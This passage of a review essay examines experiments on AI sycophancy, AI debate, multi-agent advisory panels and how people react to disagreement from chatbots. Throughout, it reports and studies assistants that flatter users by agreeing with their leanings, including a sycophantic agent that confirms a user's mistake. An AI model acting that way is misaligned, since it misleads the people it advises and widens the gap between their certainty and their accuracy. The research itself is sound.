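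The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Chatting with it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, whereas reinforcing their leanings would have moved them further apart. Without a chat, the two sides' decisions differed by about one standard deviation (a measure of spread), and the ordinary assistant reduced that gap by about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although only ten estimates were even marginally significant individually.

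With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of considerations supported the user's leaning, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. So sycophancy did push people towards their initial view, but with the ordinary assistant other influences outweighed it. In a survey of 249 experts, 82% had instead predicted that a sycophantic assistant would drive the two sides apart.

On the tasks that had correct answers, the ordinary assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised certainty by 0.14. Conlon and Schwardmann read this as a sign that people were learning. But the two numbers are on different scales, so they can't be used to tell whether people's certainty matched their accuracy better or worse than before. The more sycophantic assistant reduced errors by less, though the difference wasn't always significant, and raised certainty by more. Extra agreement therefore seems to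 have widened the gap between people's accuracy and their certainty.

These results look like a contradiction of the earlier ones, but the comparisons differ:

| Study | Sycophantic condition | Compared with | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Replies that affirm the user | Replies that don't | More conviction of being right, less willingness to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic chatbots | Disagreeable chatbots, among others | More extreme and certain attitudes |
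| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary GPT-5.1 | Examples chosen at random | Fewer people found the rule, and confidence rose |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | No chat | More moderate decisions, smaller errors, more certainty |

An ordinary assistant can be better than no adviser but worse than an independent one. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that Rathje's team found an effect on political attitudes only from models instructed to agree or disagree, not from standard models.

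The kind of task also matters. In the number puzzle, people could learn only from the examples the assistant selected. In the thirty decisions, they had a full description of the problem, and the assistant could do a calculation or mention something they had missed. Even when 62% of considerations favour the user's side, the 38% that don't are the ones the user is less likely to have thought of already. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage where a person's identity or self-image is at stake, which is the case in both politics and personal quarrels.

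Findings also differ on whether people like being agreed with. Cheng's and Rathje's participants preferred the sycophantic versions, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This is probably because the alternative in that study was already quite agreeable, whereas in the other two it challenged the user.

Most of these conversations lasted only a few minutes. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but they examined how people approach their closest relationships, not how accurately people make decisions.

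A system with several agents has to do better than an ordinary assistant, which already improves many decisions. This is a harder standard than headlines about sycophancy suggest. Doing better than an assistant instructed to flatter users is much weaker evidence that the system helps.

### Two opposed debaters or one advocate

The most direct test of whether disagreement affects people's accuracy used claims about COVID-19. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether claims were true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and rated their confidence. They then spent three rounds with GPT-4o and answered again.

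In the debate condition, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. Participants could question either copy. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Advisers in both conditions had reference sources to cite. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
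| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

After debate, people were about ten points more accurate than after hearing one adviser. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that this advantage was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance). But debate raised each group's accuracy by seven points. The groups differed because the single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, they kept that answer in only 39.5% of sessions, while sceptics kept theirs in 60.9%. Prior belief therefore affected people's resistance to a misleading adviser more than it affected their gains from debate.

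Debate's ten-point advantage was measured against an adviser that argued for a false answer half the time, by design, whereas an ordinary assistant tries to give the right answer. Based on the session counts in the paper, people ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If they responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would be about 70%, the same as after debate, and with a more reliable adviser it would be higher.

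People were right only about 60% of the time on their own, so a sycophantic adviser can't reach that level by agreeing with them. The closest comparison in the experiment is the 225 sessions in which the adviser happened to argue for the participant's own answer. Accuracy in those sessions rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%. Debate therefore looks clearly better than an assistant that always takes the user's side, but it may be worse than a good assistant that doesn't.

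Debate also improved the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a person's confidence, expressed as a probability, and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if wrong). Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so a lower average is better. The average was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after one adviser. A person who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the average after one adviser.

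Accuracy explains only about 0.03 of that 0.104 gap, since a perfectly calibrated person scores 0.21 when always 70% sure and 0.24 when always 60% sure. Most of the gap therefore comes from how well people's confidence matched whether they were right. People were still overconfident after debate, especially when they were more than 80% sure. But among mainstream participants who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 9.9 points with debate, compared with 20.0 with one adviser.

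The 896 sessions came from at most 68 people, so they aren't 896 independent observations. The study also didn't include a condition in which a single assistant presents the case for both sides, which may be its biggest gap.

### Panels of one, three and five

Advisers on a panel can agree, unlike those in a debate. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to the number of advisers and to how those advisers split. Their 348 participants, recruited in Japan, made 50 predictions each. Depending on their group, they predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each time, they made an initial prediction, read the advisers' predictions one at a time, and then made a final one.

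These advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, rather than language models. GPT-4o only turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Every tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. The trees had no access to the participant's guess or one another's predictions, so they couldn't be sycophantic toward the participant or each other. The experiment therefore isolates how people react to a panel whose members make their predictions independently.

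Before any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, they reached 70.6% with one tree and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the median person reached 64% with one tree and 68% with three. Five trees were not significantly better than one in either task, and panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending.

Those gains look modest compared with what people could have achieved by copying the trees' answers. Anyone who always followed a single tree would have scored 70%, and the median person in the dating task scored less than that even with three trees to consult. The majority of three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, would be right 78% of the time. The trees weren't independent, so their majority was probably less accurate than that, but people still seem to have used only part of the information available from the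 panel.

How they used it depended on whether the panel was unanimous. The table covers cases in which a person's first prediction differed from the majority of three trees:

| Task | Panel | Accepted a correct majority | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | All three agree | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Two against one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | All three agree | 54% | 42% |
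| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | All three agree | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Two against one | 37% | 65% |

When a unanimous panel was wrong, most people who had started with the right answer abandoned it, which is overreliance. When one tree dissented, people kept their right answers two or three times as often in the income and dating tasks, but they also rejected many more good corrections. Overall, when people's first answer differed from the panel's, they ended up right 47 to 51% of the time if the panel was split and 53 to 57% if it was unanimous. The dissent made people more independent but not more accurate. Similarly, showing language models both answers side by side made them less willing to switch in either direction.

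Tsuchiya and Baba also did not control when a dissenter appeared. There was one whenever the trees disagreed, which is more likely on hard cases, so people may have been right to rely less on the panel in those cases. Researchers would have to show people the same case with and without a dissenting adviser to isolate the effect of dissent.

With five trees, a single dissenter again made people less likely to switch to the majority. The share who switched fell from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The drop in the income task was smaller and not statistically significant. When the panel split three to two, only 21 to 30% switched, and accuracy was no higher after the advice than before it. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion.

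A probability calculation gives that explanation some support. If advisers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, two-to-one and three-to-two majorities are both right 70% of the time, because all but one of the votes cancel out. Yet people improved after seeing a two-to-one split and not after a three-to-two split. The two extra advisers may make the evidence harder to use even though they add none on balance. The comparison is loose because the trees had correlated errors and the two kinds of split occurred on different cases.

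On average, advice made people more confident at every panel size, though the rise was not significant for five trees in the reoffending task. The effect depended on whether the panel agreed. In the income task, a unanimous panel of three raised confidence from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6, while a split panel of three lowered it from 3.47 to 3.26. A three-to-two split among five lowered it from 3.79 to 3.17. These shifts make sense, because the trees were more accurate when they agreed. But the ratings can't show whether calibration improved, since a rating of 4 out of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

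Unanimity was useful evidence here because each tree had learned from a different random sample of the data. If people respond the same way to personas that all run on one language model, they will rely just as strongly on a unanimous panel, with much less reason to do so.

Making such personas look human probably matters little. In a second study with 88 new participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three trees faces, names and a conversational tone. Accuracy and reliance were about the same as with the plain version.

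### When one of two advisers agrees with the user

People with two advisers can also find support for a mistake when either adviser shares it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports this from trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. Nine teams chose AI teammates from 16 agents that ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and made a final decision. The players made 1,440 such decisions.

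The combined teams did better than either the people or the agents alone. Gor and colleagues found that the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to accept a correct suggestion, and that wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one of the two agents gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time, and stronger teams were especially prone to this.

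Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It could also be majority voting, because the team and one agent outnumber the other agent two to one. The 64.5% covers only cases in which the team was wrong. If a team's answer was usually right when one agent agreed with it, keeping that answer was a good policy even though it failed in these cases. A fair test of bias would also include cases in which the team was right to keep its answer.

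Even one sycophantic agent in a group can seriously mislead the user. If it has read the user's opinion and agrees out of sycophancy, its answer is as reassuring as one reached independently, though it only repeats what the user already thought. A panel that includes such an agent may therefore protect the user less than the presence of dissenting members suggests. Keeping the user's opinion from the agents until they have answered would avoid this.

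Across the tournaments, when the people and the agents disagreed, choosing an answer by the agents' stated confidence did about as well as chance. When one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, the team correctly answered nitrogen. One agent agreed with 87% confidence, and the other answered carbon with 93%. Calibration is therefore a problem for the advisers as well as for the people they advise, and a panel that displays poorly calibrated scores may lead its user to trust the wrong member.

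Explanations were more useful. When an agent pointed to specific clues in the question, teams were 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer. But people also trusted explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, and these features did not predict a correct answer. Coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs. The teams' share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, but they learned the correct answers as they played, which a user who asks a panel for advice often never does.

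## Experiments on people: opposing viewpoints and defensive reactions

Many questions that people bring to an assistant, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, have no agreed answer. Researchers can't score accuracy on these, so they study how people react to being contradicted. A person may consider the opposing view, ignore it, or become more attached to their own.

A well-known experiment suggests that exposure to opposing views doesn't always help. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Republican and Democratic Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to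 chance. The result is a reason for caution about AI panels, but it may not carry over to them, because people can question a panel and couldn't question the reposts.

### Measuring defensiveness

The most direct measure of defensive reactions is a reactance scale. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) uses a typical one. People rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that a message made them angry, irritated, annoyed or aggravated. They also rate whether it threatened their freedom to choose, or tried to manipulate or pressure them. These ratings are self-reported, and someone can feel annoyed by good advice and still take it.

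Other measures are harder to interpret. Low trust in an adviser may be a defence against an unwelcome message or a fair judgement of bad advice. Researchers measure counter-arguing by asking people to list their thoughts and counting those that attack the message, but careful readers also look for flaws. Time spent on opposing material shows attention, which may be friendly or hostile.

Opinion change is an imperfect test of open-mindedness. Suppose two people strongly support self-driving cars and then hear the case against them. One drops from 6 to 4 on a six-point scale because she feels outnumbered. The other stays at 6 but can now explain her opponents' best argument and is less sure of her own. The test would not detect any change in the second person, even though she has done more thinking. Some studies therefore also measure confidence or intellectual humility, which is a readiness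 to accept that one's views may be wrong.

Polarisation scores have a similar weakness. They measure how far a person is from the middle of the scale, which is 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Someone who moves from 5 to 2 has switched sides but still scores 1.5, while someone who only softens from 5 to 4 drops to 0.5.

### Outnumbered by agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether a group of agents pressures a person the way Asch's coached students did. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents agreed with the person on one topic and disagreed on the other. Everyone read the same scripted arguments in the same order, so only the number of apparent speakers varied. GPT-4 added short replies to what people wrote.

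| Number of agents | Reported some change of opinion when agents disagreed | Reported pressure to agree | Rise in polarisation when agents agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 18% | 3% | 0.25 |
| Three | 29% | 12% | 0.13 |
| Five | 37% | 20% | 0.58 |

On the opinion scale, people who faced three disagreeing agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. The number of agents made a detectable difference when the topic was video games, but not when it was self-driving cars.

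People in the five-agent group felt more pressure than those with one agent, but their opinions didn't shift significantly more. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents were so overbearing that they provoked reactance. That is possible, but they didn't measure reactance, and with about 30 people per group, chance could easily make one comparison significant and another not. The polarisation result is also weaker than it looks, because although five agreeing agents polarised people more than three did, neither group differed significantly from people with one agent.

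The effect on pressure was more consistent. On a seven-point scale of normative influence, which included feeling obliged to agree, the average rose from 3.13 with one agent to 3.83 with five when the topic was self-driving cars, and from 2.92 to 3.72 when it was video games. Ratings of informational influence didn't differ significantly, which makes sense because the arguments were identical. Any extra persuasion from the larger groups therefore came from the number of agents rather than better evidence.

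The agent that hosted the discussion may have added to the pressure by pointing out that the others all agreed. One participant said this made them feel like an outsider for a moment, and another compared the agents to a "high school clique". Kumarappan and Mujoo found that language models yielded more often when a line announced unanimity, and people may do the same.

All the agents in a discussion held the same view, so this experiment is about unanimity rather than structured disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues at one point cite it as evidence that several distinct perspectives can broaden what users encounter, but users in the experiment encountered only one. The experiment does give reason to worry about panels whose members converge on a view the user doesn't share. No participant had an ally, and a single dissenting agent might relieve the pressure, since people were more independent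 when the panel was split in Tsuchiya and Baba's prediction tasks. Song's team left testing the effect of a dissenter to future work.

They also conclude that younger and less educated people are more susceptible to groups of agents. The evidence on age is modest and appears only in some conditions. Less education was associated with more felt pressure only among people who talked to a single agent, so that finding doesn't support the conclusion about groups.

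### A chatbot that always disagrees

A second team led by Tianqi Song tested disagreement from a single chatbot instead of a group. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students each talked to one of three versions of a GPT-3.5 chatbot about whether economic growth can help protect the environment. The balanced version gave one argument for the student's view and one against it, the opposing version always disagreed, and the reinforcing version always agreed. The students then discussed the topic with a research assistant who posed as an ordinary discussion partner, disagreed at first and gradually moved towards consensus.

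| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance | Trust in the chatbot, from 1 to 7 | Later exchanges in which students voiced agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 31% | 5.49 | 39% |
| Opposing | 59% | 4.56 | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 33% | 5.17 | 49% |

The opposing chatbot changed the most minds, but participants trusted it the least. Its lead over the balanced version in minds changed is statistically significant. Its lead over the reinforcing version falls just short of the usual threshold for significance when the same test is applied to the counts. The paper reports this second comparison as non-significant in one place and significant in another.

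A third of the students changed their stance even after a chatbot had supported it. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, so some of these students may just have thought about the question for longer. The extra 26 to 28 percentage points are therefore a better measure of the effect of opposition than the full 59%. If the aim is open-mindedness, the balanced chatbot's lower figure isn't necessarily a failure, because a student who hears both sides may have good reason to keep her view.

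The opposing chatbot also did not make students more combative. Students openly disagreed with the research assistant in 11 to 14% of exchanges, whichever chatbot they had used. Those who had used the opposing chatbot voiced agreement less often than those who had used the reinforcing chatbot, who may have picked up its tendency to agree.

Opposition did not backfire here the way it did for Bail's Republicans. As possible reasons, Song and colleagues point out that students could answer back, in private, on an abstract topic that few people build their identity around. They think the result may not hold for politics or religion. It might hold for some divisive topics, since COVID-19 sceptics in Rahman's experiment became more accurate after watching two AI debaters. But those debates were about factual claims with evidence attached, and accuracy does not measure how defensive the sceptics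 felt.

How a chatbot argues also seems to matter. According to Song's team, Tanprasert and colleagues found that a persuasive debating chatbot led people to reflect on their own views, while an eristic one, designed to win the argument, led them to strengthen their counterarguments.

### Watching personas argue

In both of these studies, the agents argued with the user. The members of a panel can instead argue with one another while the user watches, which may feel less like an attack. In *Argumentative Experience* (2024), Li Shi and colleagues built a system in which personas generated by a language model debated a controversial issue. People used both this system and a search system while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. The debates reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, more than the search system did, and people became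 less convinced of their initial views.

This is closer to the structured disagreement that developers propose, and eye tracking is a useful check on what people say they read. But the baseline was a search system, and a single assistant that gave the same arguments in one reply might have done as well. Also, becoming less convinced is an improvement only if the person was too sure to begin with.

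People who dislike opposing views may never open a debate. To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues had 18 people try out and help design AI characters that discuss social media posts with the reader in *See Widely, Think Wisely* (2024). The participants' responses suggested that dialogue among several characters, combined with game-like rewards, could motivate people to engage with views they oppose. A design study this small can identify features worth testing, but it can't establish how much they reduce bias.

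### Objections to one's own work

People may be more defensive about something they have made than about an opinion on the environment. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems. After a first draft, each student spent about 15 minutes on one of three activities and then revised. Some reviewed their draft without help, some worked through written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and the rest received objections from a GPT-4.1 agent that the researchers had deliberately given an adversarial tone. The agent attributed each objection to someone with a stake in the site, such as an elderly resident without a smartphone.

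| Average per student | Own review | Written instructions | Arguing agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| "Reconsidered what makes a design effective", from 1 to 7 | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| "The activity changed my design thinking", from 1 to 7 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students who faced the agent edited more than three times as many ideas as those who reviewed their drafts alone, and they reported more reconsideration. One student had proposed a chatbot that would resolve every question online. After the objection about elderly residents, the student changed it to one that records the problem and passes the caller to the city's call centre.

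The agent's advantage over the written instructions is much less certain. The two groups gave identical ratings for reconsideration, and the differences in edits and new ideas were not significant. Han and Martelaro still claim in their abstract that students generated and discarded more ideas with the agent than with the instructions. With 15 students per group, the study could have missed a real difference, but most of the measured benefit came from having to think about conflicting interests at all. The researchers counted changes but had no one grade the designs, so the study can't establish that the revised websites were better.

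Few students seem to have taken the hostile tone personally. They rated the interaction 5.13 out of 7 for enjoyment, and one said they had skipped over the aggression and read for information. Another felt that the agent had dismissed the whole design. The students labelled about half of the agent's points useful and a quarter not useful.

The system also let students mark parts of the design for the agent to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did so, for example to protect a plan to use AI. They may have been right to settle some questions and move on, but the same control lets a defensive user block criticism of the idea that most needs it.

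### Polite, blunt or surprising

Cox and colleagues varied the wording of criticism while keeping its purpose the same. Their 158 participants imagined they were about to do something unwise, such as ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot running GPT-4o then tried to change their minds in one of three styles. The direct version told them what they should and shouldn't do. The polite version asked whether they had considered something else. The third version used "verbal leakage", in which the chatbot appears to let its disapproval slip out and then corrects itself.

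| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Politeness caused the least anger and people found it the most persuasive, but they also found it unsurprising, and some called it boring. Cox and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding reactance and keeping people engaged. In a single message this drawback seems minor, since people reported stopping to think at similar rates in all three conditions. Boredom could matter more over months of use. Ghosh and colleagues raise a related concern that users of panels may learn to predict what the sceptical persona will say and stop listening to it.

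Even the direct messages caused little anger, but the participants were defending choices that the researchers had invented for them. People would probably get angrier if a message challenged their real habits and beliefs. The results also concern instructions about behaviour, and telling people what to eat threatens their freedom more obviously than presenting an argument does.

A short added phrase may make bluntness easier to tolerate. Cox and colleagues cite work by Carpenter and Pascual, who found that adding "but you are free" to a direct request made it seem less threatening than either a direct request alone or a polite one, and more people complied. An assistant can add such a phrase whether it works alone or in a panel.

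### Whether it takes more than one agent

The opposing chatbot always contradicted the student, so when a student came round to its position, it changed sides. Some students noticed and trusted it less. Song and colleagues suggest giving each viewpoint to a separate agent, so that the user can hear opposition without any agent contradicting itself. That is an advantage over a single chatbot told to disagree. But a single assistant that sets out both sides avoids this problem too, because it doesn't take a side, and the balanced chatbot was the most trusted of the three.

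Ghosh and colleagues make a broader case for panels. They reason that a single polished answer leaves the user with little to do, whereas several competing views force the user to compare them. However, most of the human studies they cite for the benefits of this effort used single-voice systems. In one, 94 university students worked with either an ordinary chatbot or one that asked Socratic questions. Those with the questioning chatbot scored higher on their research projects and on a measure of reflective thinking. Ghosh and colleagues accept that panels still need a direct comparison with single-voice systems.

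They also cite a study by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, which found that people resist opposing views less when they come from an AI, because they see it as less biased and less intent on persuading them. A panel could lose this advantage if it labels its members as partisans, because the labels would make each member's purpose obvious.

The best evidence on simple alternatives comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version used a second call to the model to remove validating language from each draft. The challenging version added a hidden exchange in which the user asked the model to point out flaws. In their main experiment, they assigned 1,364 people to one of these versions or to no AI. Those with an assistant discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

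People who used the sycophantic version ended up no less intellectually humble than those who used the neutral one. During the sessions, they felt no more certain of their views than the neutral group, but more certain than people who used the challenging version. So removing flattery from an assistant may not be enough to make people question themselves, and the assistant may need to challenge them.

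In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic version didn't make them blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral version did. Cheng and colleagues had found that sycophantic replies made people surer that they were in the right than critical replies did. The two studies didn't measure identical outcomes, but their differing results support the suspicion that criticism accounted for part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found.

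None of these comparisons includes a group of agents that disagree with each other. Researchers could fill this gap with one change to the method in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*. They would write arguments for and against a view, then have one agent present both sides to some people and two opposed agents present the same arguments to others. If both groups of people reacted the same way, the benefit would come from the arguments, and a developer could use one assistant.

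### What people prefer to use

A system that disagrees can help only if people keep using it. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to each of their three assistants, unlabeled, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The share who gave usefulness as their reason didn't differ by choice, so few people seem to have mistaken agreement for better advice.

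*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* looked at ratings instead of choices, using four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. They rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the model with no special instructions, even though the objective persona's instructions included staying respectful. Neither of the two sycophantic personas was rated higher than the uninstructed model.

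That last result suggests that people penalise an assistant for being less agreeable than they are used to, but don't reward extra flattery. The uninstructed model was already agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a benchmark of questions about AI research, compared with 54.8% for the objective persona and 89.5% for the most sycophantic one. The result also fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people liked a more sycophantic assistant slightly less than an ordinary one.

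The persona users disliked didn't clearly help them. It made them more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions than the uninstructed model did, but they changed those opinions about as often with every persona. In a second study, 198 people used the personas for feedback on emails they had written, and an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final versions. If a more critical assistant doesn't lead to better emails, people aren't irrational to prefer a more pleasant one. The objective persona did better in tests where a user insisted on a falsehood, and users who are wrong in that way may never find out how an assistant's agreement harmed them.

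People may also keep using an assistant they like less. In the three-week experiment, people with the challenging version dropped out at about the same rate as the others, but they were paid to return. The design students enjoyed arguing with their agent, perhaps because they expected criticism of a draft and had some control over it. Someone asking about a quarrel with a friend may want comfort before criticism.

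A panel might soften the penalty by including both a supportive voice and a critical one, but users could then listen only to the supportive one. Ghosh and colleagues warn that users who choose their own personas may invite only the disagreement they find comfortable. A test of whether people would keep using a panel therefore has to record both whether they come back and which members they consult, mute or remove.
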